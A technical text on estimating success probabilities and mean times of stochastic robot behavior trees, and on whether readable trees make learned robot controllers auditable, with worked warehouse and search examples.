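Evidence about a trained policy is usually a success rate, such as 95 good grasps in 100 trials. This can be enough to calculate how often the whole tree will succeed and how long it will take, though it doesn't prove that every delivery will succeed.

Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren (2014), in *Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees*, worked out a method for this. It applies to a stochastic behavior tree, in which every action meets three conditions:

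- It returns Running for a while, then Success or Failure, and doesn't change this answer until its parent has finished.
- The engineer knows its probability of success, p.
- Its time to succeed and its time to fail are random, with known means s and f. Both have an exponential distribution, so an action that has run for a minute is no closer to finishing than one that has just started.

The conditions in the tree must also keep the same status while their parent runs.

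### From a tree to a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. For a control node, each state records which children have succeeded or failed so far. A Fallback with three children has seven states: three in which a child is still running, three in which one of the children has succeeded, and one in which all have failed. Solving the chain's equations gives the probability of each state at time t. Adding up the probabilities of the success states gives the probability that the node has succeeded by then.

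The node now has a success probability and two mean times, just like an action, so the calculation can continue up to the root. If the success probabilities don't change over time, the rules for two children are:

| | Sequence | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | p₁p₂ | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Mean time to success | s₁ + s₂ | [p₁s₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂(f₁ + s₂)] / [p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂] |
| Mean time to failure | [(1 − p₁)f₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)(s₁ + f₂)] / (1 − p₁p₂) | f₁ + f₂ |

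Suppose a robot runs Grasp, Move to goal and Place in a Sequence, and each succeeds 95% of the time. The Sequence succeeds with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. If the three actions take 10, 60 and 10 seconds on average when they succeed, a successful Sequence takes 80 seconds on average.

The engineer then adds a second way of grasping under a Fallback. It works 80% of the time and takes 30 seconds, and the original Grasp needs 20 seconds to fail. Grasping now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99, in a mean time of

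(0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 50) / 0.99 ≈ 11.6 seconds.

The probability of a delivery rises to 0.893 and its mean time to 81.6 seconds. The mean time increases only because it now includes deliveries that would previously have failed.

### Searching for an object

Colledanchise and colleagues use the example of a two-armed robot that has to find an object and pick it up. It searches the floor, then the drawers, then the closet. It tries to grasp the object with one hand, and if that fails, with two.

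| Action | Probability of success | Mean seconds to succeed | Mean seconds to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the floor | 0.3 | 60 | 100 |
| Search the drawers | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Search the closet | 0.2 | 200 | 179 |
| One-handed grasp | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Two-handed grasp | 0.5 | 10 | 20 |

(The published table swaps the two times for the floor and has a one-handed grasp failing after 0.05 seconds. The values here are the ones that reproduce the published results.)

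The search succeeds 88.8% of the time and the grasp 55%, so the whole task succeeds 49% of the time, after 169 seconds on average. Searching the drawers before the floor raises the chance of finishing within 100 seconds from about 20% to about 30%, and cuts the mean time of a successful search from 159 to 114 seconds. It doesn't change the final probability of success.

About 80,000 simulated runs gave mean times within 0.18% of the calculated ones. (The paper prints this as 0.0018%, apparently a fraction with a percent sign added.) The simulated actions drew their results from the same distributions that the calculation assumes, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but does not test how well real actions fit the model.

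The exponential distribution is often a poor fit. A robot with a top speed of 2 meters per second needs at least 10 seconds to drive 20 meters. If its mean time is 20 seconds, the exponential distribution gives it a 39% chance of arriving in less than 10 seconds. The mean times in the table of rules don't depend on the shape of the distribution, but the chance of meeting a deadline does.

### When a step can come undone

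In the warehouse tree, conditions can change status while their parent runs. *Have item*, for example, can succeed on one tick and fail on the next. An engineer can still use a Markov chain, with one state for each operating region instead of one for each combination of finished children.

Suppose Grasp always works and takes 10 seconds, and carrying the item to the goal takes 60 seconds. On half of its trips, however, the robot drops the item after 30 seconds and has to grasp it again. It drops the item once per delivery on average, which adds 40 seconds, so the average delivery takes 110 seconds instead of 70. In this model the robot always reaches the goal eventually, because the tree rechecks its conditions and repeats the grasp after each drop. The unreliable action therefore only delays the delivery, unless there is a time limit, in which case the delay can cause a failure.

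### Alternatives that fail together

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the actions succeed or fail independently, but this assumption hardly matters for a Sequence of reliable actions. If three actions each fail 5% of the time, the Sequence succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time, however the failures are related. Assuming independence gives 85.7%, which is close to the worst case.

For a Fallback, the assumption matters much more. Two alternatives that each succeed 80% of the time have a combined success rate of 96% if they are independent. Now suppose that both always fail in the same 10% of situations, perhaps because the item is wedged under a shelf. To reach 80% overall, each must succeed in 8/9 of the remaining situations. Together they reach

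0.9 × (1 − 1/9 × 1/9) = 0.889.

The robot now fails in 11% of runs instead of 4%, even though neither action has become worse. Testing each action separately can't reveal this. The engineer needs the second action's success rate when the first has just failed, which is 44% here, not 80%.

A retry is a Fallback whose alternatives are all the same policy, so they are even more likely to fail together. Suzuki and colleagues assumed that attempts are independent when they estimated that their smoothie robot would complete its whole task with probability 0.34. Under this assumption, an action that works with probability p succeeds within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. The robot got a strawberry into the blender in 3 of 10 trials, which gives 0.66 for each strawberry. The recipe needs two strawberries, and if it needed six, the estimate for the whole task would drop to 0.06.

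If the policy always succeeded on three strawberries in ten and never on the other seven, retrying would not help, and the estimate for the two-strawberry recipe would be about 0.07. The real figure is probably in between, since a failed attempt may roll the strawberry into a better position. The small number of trials matters just as much, because with 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. That puts the estimate for the whole task between 3% and 72%, even if the attempts are independent.

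### Rates that depend on where the action starts

The success rate of a learned action often varies with the situation. In the experiment with the ball and the box, for example, how well *Push* worked depended on how fast the ball arrived. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calculates the success probability of a sequence of skills from a particular starting state and particular motion parameters. A logically correct sequence can still fail because the arm can't reach its target or an object is in the way.

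An engineer can approximate this by dividing the states in which an action starts into a few regions and measuring a rate for each. Suppose Grasp succeeds 95% of the time when the robot arrives slowly and 60% when it arrives fast. If one arrival in ten is fast, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915.

If the engineer then retrains Move to item to save time, and half of its arrivals become fast, Grasp's overall rate falls to 0.775, even though Grasp hasn't changed. The two regional rates are still valid, so the engineer only has to measure the new Move to item and how often it arrives fast. This works only if the regions capture whatever about the arrival affects Grasp. If the new policy also arrives at an angle that the old one never used, the engineer has to test Grasp again.

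Robot logs already contain much of the data needed for these calculations. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) estimates a failure probability for each transition between skills. The planner could use these estimates to add a camera check before risky steps or choose a less worn brick, but for now people make these changes by hand.

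### How many trials a bound needs

If an action fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1% and n = 300 this is 0.049, so 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. In general, the engineer needs about 3/q runs if none fails and about 4.7/q if one fails, which is roughly 475 runs for q = 1%.

The runs must start from the kinds of states in which the tree will start the action, and the policy must stay fixed. If the policy is retrained, the earlier runs no longer give a bound for it. Separate bounds for four regions of starting states require 300 runs in each region, or 1,200 in total.

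Testing the whole tree may take fewer runs than testing each action separately. If each of three actions in a Sequence fails less than 1% of the time, the Sequence fails less than 3% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. But to be 95% confident in all three bounds at once, the engineer needs about 408 runs of each action without a failure, or 1,224 in total. A hundred runs of the complete Sequence without a failure give the same 3% bound at the same confidence, and they include the real handovers between actions. Testing actions separately is mainly useful when the engineer reuses them in other trees or replaces one of them.

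Multiplying the failure rates of a Fallback's alternatives makes it look much more reliable than the tests justify. If two alternatives each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail in about one run out of 10,000. Confirming that rate directly takes about 30,000 runs, because the backup is tested under real conditions only when the first action has failed. An engineer who tests each alternative 300 times and multiplies the results is relying on the independence assumption for nearly all of the claimed reliability.

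### Inferring the leaf from noisy data

Counting successes requires knowing which leaf was running and how it ended. A robot can log this, but a person carrying out a procedure leaves only indirect evidence, such as the motion of a surgical tool. *Hidden Markov Models derived from Behavior Trees* (Hannaford, 2019) addresses this by adding a success probability and a distribution of sensor readings to each leaf. The tree then corresponds to exactly one hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states an observer can't see directly. The model has one state per leaf and two more for the tree's overall success and failure. Each leaf has only two possible next states, one after Success and one after Failure.

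Standard algorithms can then estimate which leaves ran. In simulations with models of 6 and 16 states, they worked well when the typical readings of neighboring leaves were more than one standard deviation apart, and almost perfectly at five.

Learning the success probabilities from the same readings worked much less well. Hannaford started the algorithm from values with a typical error of about 0.1, and fitting increased the error to between 0.2 and 0.6. It is therefore better to label some recordings by hand and count the successes, as Hannaford suggests for obtaining the initial values.

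### Probabilistic model checking

A probabilistic model checker does the same kind of calculation for larger models, in which the robot's surroundings can also change at random. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) describes the two main queries, which compute the probability of eventually reaching a success state and the expected reward collected on the way. If each second earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is the expected time. For a tree that can fail, the engineer should query the expected time until either Success or Failure, because the usual definition makes the expected time to success infinite if some runs never succeed.

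An exact calculation has to cover every state of the model. Statistical model checking instead simulates runs until the estimate is precise enough. In *AS2FM*, Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues (2025) translate a behavior tree and models of the robot's other software and surroundings into a form that a statistical model checker can simulate. They asked for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. A standard bound shows that about 18,400 runs are always enough for this. That many runs would be impractical on a real robot but took less than a second in their model.

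Henkel and colleagues tested their method on an assembly robot that drops its block in half of all runs. The tree should start a recovery within a set time, but the checker calculated a probability of only 0.499 that a run met this requirement. The tree used a Sequence with memory, which checked for a fallen block only before the robot started moving it. After they replaced this with a Sequence that rechecks the condition, the probability rose to 1.

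A success probability of 1 from simulated runs is not a proof, since the method can miss rare cases. It is convincing here because the dangerous event happens in about half of the runs. If the drop rate were one in a million, the original tree would probably have passed too. In exchange, the method scales better than BehaVerify. On a grid world where a robot has to reach random goals, its running time grew linearly with the size of the grid, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. BehaVerify was faster up to a size of 110.

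### Using the estimates to change the tree

Engineers can use estimates like these to improve the tree. *Planning under Uncertainty from Behaviour Trees* (2025) starts with a hand-written tree and adjusts when each action runs. For example, if a route is often blocked near the end, the robot may do better to take another one from the start. According to CONVINCE's *REFINE-PLAN Tutorial*, the software takes its states from the tree's conditions and blackboard, then learns two models of each action in simulation, one for the outcome and one for the cost. Unlike a single success rate, the outcome model can account for the state in which the action starts. The refined behavior took less time than the original tree in navigation and search tasks.

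Other researchers have software write the tree from scratch. In *Learning Behavior Trees for Robotic Task Planning by Monte Carlo Search*, Scheide, Best and Hollinger describe the permitted trees with a formal grammar and search through them. Early results on a marine search-and-response task were promising. The search needs some restriction like this because there are so many possible trees. Hannaford counts about 1.86 billion with ten leaves, even if only Sequences and Fallbacks are allowed. In 2025 Scheide's group followed this with a method for synthesizing compact trees for tasks with uncertain outcomes.

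## Whether a readable tree makes a learned system auditable

Behavior trees are often chosen because they are easier to read than a trained network. But someone who has to approve a warehouse robot can only partly judge from the tree whether people can work safely next to it.

Four properties of a system are easy to confuse. A system is modular if an engineer can replace one part without changing the others. It is readable if a person can tell from the diagram what the robot will do. It is verifiable if someone can prove that the system, or at least a model of it, has a stated property. It is auditable if an outsider can check, from documents and records, whether the robot does what its makers claim.

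A system can have one of these properties without the others. A tree with 2,000 nodes can be modular but very hard to read. A readable design can also be wrong, as Biggar and colleagues show with their solar-powered drone. Its first controller checked the weather and then the battery, which looks sensible. Their software found a run in which it was windy and the battery was low. The drone climbed to avoid the weather, and its battery ran out in the air. When they put the battery check first, the drone landed with a low battery and never took off again. The controller needed one more change to meet the specification.

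### What the modularity theorem covers

To measure modularity, Biggar and colleagues turn a controller into a graph. Each leaf of a tree becomes a node, and arrows labeled Success or Failure lead to the leaf that gets the tick next. The graph's cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how much it branches, is

a + s − n + 1,

where a is the number of arrows, n the number of nodes, and s the number of nodes with no outgoing arrow. The warehouse tree has 10 leaves and 13 arrows, and only *Move to item* has no outgoing arrow, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5.

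The next step is to group the nodes into modules. Control can enter a module at only one node, and where it goes afterwards depends only on the status the module returns. In a behavior tree, the modules correspond to subtrees. Collapsing each module into a single node, and doing the same inside each module, produces a set of smaller graphs. The essential complexity of the whole graph is the highest cyclomatic complexity among these smaller graphs.

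For a behavior tree, each of the smaller graphs is a simple chain, so the essential complexity is 1. Biggar and colleagues also prove the converse, that any graph with an essential complexity of 1 is equivalent to a behavior tree, if trees may use more than the usual three statuses. Ögren and Sprague call behavior trees "optimally modular" for this reason. The theorem is about essential complexity, and the warehouse tree contradicts their further claim that all trees have a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

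The theorem doesn't cover Parallel nodes, decorators or nodes with memory. More importantly for learning, the calculation excludes the contents of the leaves, so the essential complexity would still be 1 if an engineer replaced every controller in the warehouse with an untrained network. Retraining *Move to item* therefore leaves the switching logic intact, but it can change the states that *Grasp* starts from, as in the earlier example of fast arrivals.

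Biggar and colleagues also give a condition under which replacing a part of the tree is harmless. The new part must return each status that the tree acts on in exactly the same states as the old one, and it must guarantee at least as much. Any specification proved for the old system then holds for the new one. The first requirement is manageable if a hand-written condition determines the status. The second requires someone to write down what the old policy guaranteed and show that the new one guarantees it too, and a trained network doesn't come with a list of its guarantees.

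### How readable trees are in practice

Practitioners mostly say that trees are readable. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues, 2026), a manuscript under review, reports a survey of 34 practitioners. Of those who answered, 79% agreed that trees make a robot's decision logic easier to read and understand, and 3% disagreed. Asked about their own projects, 72% reported better understanding, 17% no clear effect and 10% a negative one. One respondent found it hard to work deep inside a large tree while keeping track of checks on the other side of it.

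The survey collected opinions and didn't test whether anyone could predict what a robot would do. It recruited people through LinkedIn and a robotics forum, which may have favored those who already like behavior trees. One of the researchers also spent three months helping a team at a Swedish carmaker replace a tool based on state machines. The team's safety expert found trees easier to understand but harder to start programming with.

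A controlled experiment found no clear advantage for behavior trees over state machines. In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025), end users specified robot missions in both notations. They rated both above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, with a negligible difference, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Each notation had its own editor, which may account for some of these results.

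Iovino and colleagues compared readability by counting graphical elements. By their count, a state machine that can resume at any step after an error needs 4m + 2 transitions for m actions, or 18 for four actions. But an operator can see from those transitions exactly what can happen next. Operators would need more training to read a tree, although software can help by highlighting the running node.

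Other studies did not test how well people read trees that somebody else built. In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), 35 people used CoSTAR, a system based on behavior trees, for assembly tasks and found it highly usable, which is evidence about building trees. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026), Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione compared trees with three other notations and checked their findings by surveying people who wrote the works they had analyzed.

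*Evaluating behavior trees* (Gugliermo, Cáceres-Domínguez and colleagues, 2024) addresses how to measure trees. Nodes and levels are easy to count, but the counts don't show whether readers understand the tree. A more direct test would be to give people a tree and a situation, ask which action runs next, and count the correct answers.

The diagram doesn't show everything that determines a robot's behavior. Köckemann, Calisi and colleagues, in *Planning for Automated Testing of Implicit Constraints in Behavior Trees*, point out that nodes often depend on one another through shared data or hardware. For example, *Grasp* might use a position that *Near item?* has stored, so moving the check could break the grasp. Stored variables can also make a tree behave like a state machine. *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures* (2021) shows that a reader then can't understand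 the behavior by looking at each subtree separately.

Software could also generate explanations from a tree by tracing the last tick. If someone asks why the robot stopped, the software could answer that *Safe from forklift?* returned Failure. This would correctly explain why the robot changed behavior, but if a shadow had triggered the failure, the answer would wrongly imply that a forklift was nearby.

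### A risk assessment with five practitioners

In the closest study to an audit, *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025), Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues gave a tree for a robot that picks and places items to only five practitioners, who came from four companies and had never worked with behavior trees. In individual one-hour sessions, the practitioners listed how the "place" step could fail, with causes, effects and countermeasures, and then entered the results in a tree editor.

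All five found the tree a helpful starting point. The two senior researchers who already knew the robot used it less and found it rather simple. Four wanted more detail so they would have to make fewer assumptions. Three forgot to transfer some of their results at first. One asked for version control because the tree and the list of failures would keep changing.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people find more risks with a tree than without one. The researchers plan to measure this. They also noticed that the tree might have restricted two participants' brainstorming, and reminded both that they could add to it.

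### Two robots with the same tree

Suppose two warehouse robots have the same printed tree and differ only in the network behind *Place*. The first robot lowers the item to the floor and then switches off the suction. The second switches off the suction while the item is half a meter up, so the item hits the floor at about 3 meters per second. *Item placed?* then returns Success on both robots. This could happen, since Rietz and colleagues suspected one of their own policies had learned to drop the item from an unsafe height.

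An auditor can see from the printed tree that *Place* runs only when *Have item?* and *At goal?* have succeeded, and that the forklift check takes priority over every action. If a single network did the whole job, the auditor would have to test for both properties. But the auditor can't tell from the tree which robot drops the item, how often *Have item?* is wrong, which states the robot usually reaches, or whether the network on the robot is the one the engineers tested.

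A log of ticks wouldn't reveal the problem either. For both robots, it would show *Place* running and then *Item placed?* succeeding. The second robot's log might even look better, since it would probably finish sooner.

A hand-written *Place* can drop things too, but an auditor can find the line of code that switches off the suction, and a network's weights contain no such line. A learned leaf may be more comparable to the suction cup itself. An auditor can approve a suction cup without a complete theory of rubber because the manufacturer states what it can hold and under what conditions, and tests support the figures. An auditor could treat a learned leaf the same way. The tree would then be useful because it shows when the leaf runs and therefore what the tests have to cover.

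The tree also helps after an accident, because the log shows which leaf was in control. That leaf may not have caused the accident, though. If the robot arrives too fast under *Move to item* and hits a shelf just after *Grasp* takes over, the log shows *Grasp* in control, but retraining *Grasp* may not help.

Testing the whole robot may well be the best way to measure its overall delivery rate, since complete runs include the real handovers. But ordinary runs may hardly ever reach some branches of the tree, and the auditor can use the tree to find which situations to set up to test them.

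### What an auditor would need besides the tree

For *Place*, the missing evidence could look like this:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A contract for the leaf | What should it do, and from which states? | If it starts at the goal with the item, it releases the item at most 2 cm above the floor |
| Error rates of conditions | How often is a status wrong? | How often *Have item?* succeeds with an empty gripper |
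| Tests at handover states | Does the leaf work where the previous one stops? | Runs that start at positions and speeds recorded at the end of *Move to goal* |
| Network version | Did the engineers test this network? | A digital fingerprint of the network file, stored with the test results and in every log |
| Log of ticks and sensor data | What happened in this run? | All return statuses, plus the height at which the suction went off |

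The second robot breaks the contract, which distinguishes it from the first. An item released at 2 centimeters hits the floor at only about 0.6 meters per second. *Extending Behavior Trees for Robotic Missions with Quality Requirements* (2025) provides a notation for attaching requirements of this general kind to a tree, but leaves checking them on a running robot to future work.

A contract is only a claim until tests support it. If the engineers retrain *Move to goal*, they also need new handover tests for *Place*, even though the version number of *Place* stays the same.

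Logging the statuses takes only about 2 megabytes a day for a tree with ten leaves, ten ticks a second, and four possible entries per leaf (the three statuses and "no tick"). Camera images take far more space, but without at least some of them an auditor can't tell whether a condition was right. Engineers can also add the decision trees that explain a shield, segment scores from recorded runs, or proofs about small neural leaves.

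### Learning in a form that people can read

Another approach limits learning to things an auditor can inspect. *Towards Self-Reliant Robots* (Ahmad, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, combines behavior trees with motion generators, which produce the robot's movements from adjustable parameters. Bayesian optimization tunes these parameters, using a statistical model of earlier trials to choose which values to try next. It can balance several goals, such as safety, speed and task success. The tasks included pushing an object and inserting a peg into a hole, and policies trained in simulation also worked on real robots.

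If *Place* had a parameter called "release height", an auditor could read 0.01 meters on one robot and 0.5 on the other. Someone would still have to test whether the arm releases the item at the specified height. The robot could also learn only movements that some setting of the parameters produces, which limits both its skill and the ways it can go wrong.

Ahmad uses Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model, to estimate parameters for new variations of a task from those already tuned for other variations. The auditor then has to check a function instead of a fixed number, although an engineer can still cap the release height at 2 centimeters. The thesis also describes a planner that changes the tree while the robot is working, with a vision-language model to help detect failures and suggest corrections. The log then has to record each version of the tree, because the robot may not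 have run the printed version.

In Banerjee's *Autonomous Acquisition of Behavior Trees for Robot Control*, by contrast, people write the behaviors and the robot learns when to use each one. Q-learning first produces a table with the best behavior for every combination of simple facts, such as whether the battery is low. The table then becomes a Fallback in which each branch is a Sequence of one guard and one behavior. Banerjee proves that a tree of this form can represent the best policy for the given behaviors, and that the order of the branches doesn't have to be known before learning. Another algorithm rearranges the tree into something closer to what a person would write. Banerjee tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers packages and recharges when its battery is low.

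Suppose the only facts are *Battery low* and *Have package*. If the robot learns to charge whenever the battery is low, the guard for charging is *Battery low*. If it learns to charge only when the battery is low and it has no package, the guard is "*Battery low* and not *Have package*". A reader can see from the second guard that the robot might run out of power during a delivery, which would be much harder to spot in a table of Q-values.

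With ten such facts, the table has 1,024 combinations, and the guards may turn into long lists of exceptions. Tasks with a strict order of steps also need extra facts about which behaviors have finished or failed. Banerjee's method starts from a table, which a policy with 37 continuous sensor readings doesn't have. A tree could only approximate such a policy, and if the robot kept using the original network, the auditor would be reading a description of a different controller.
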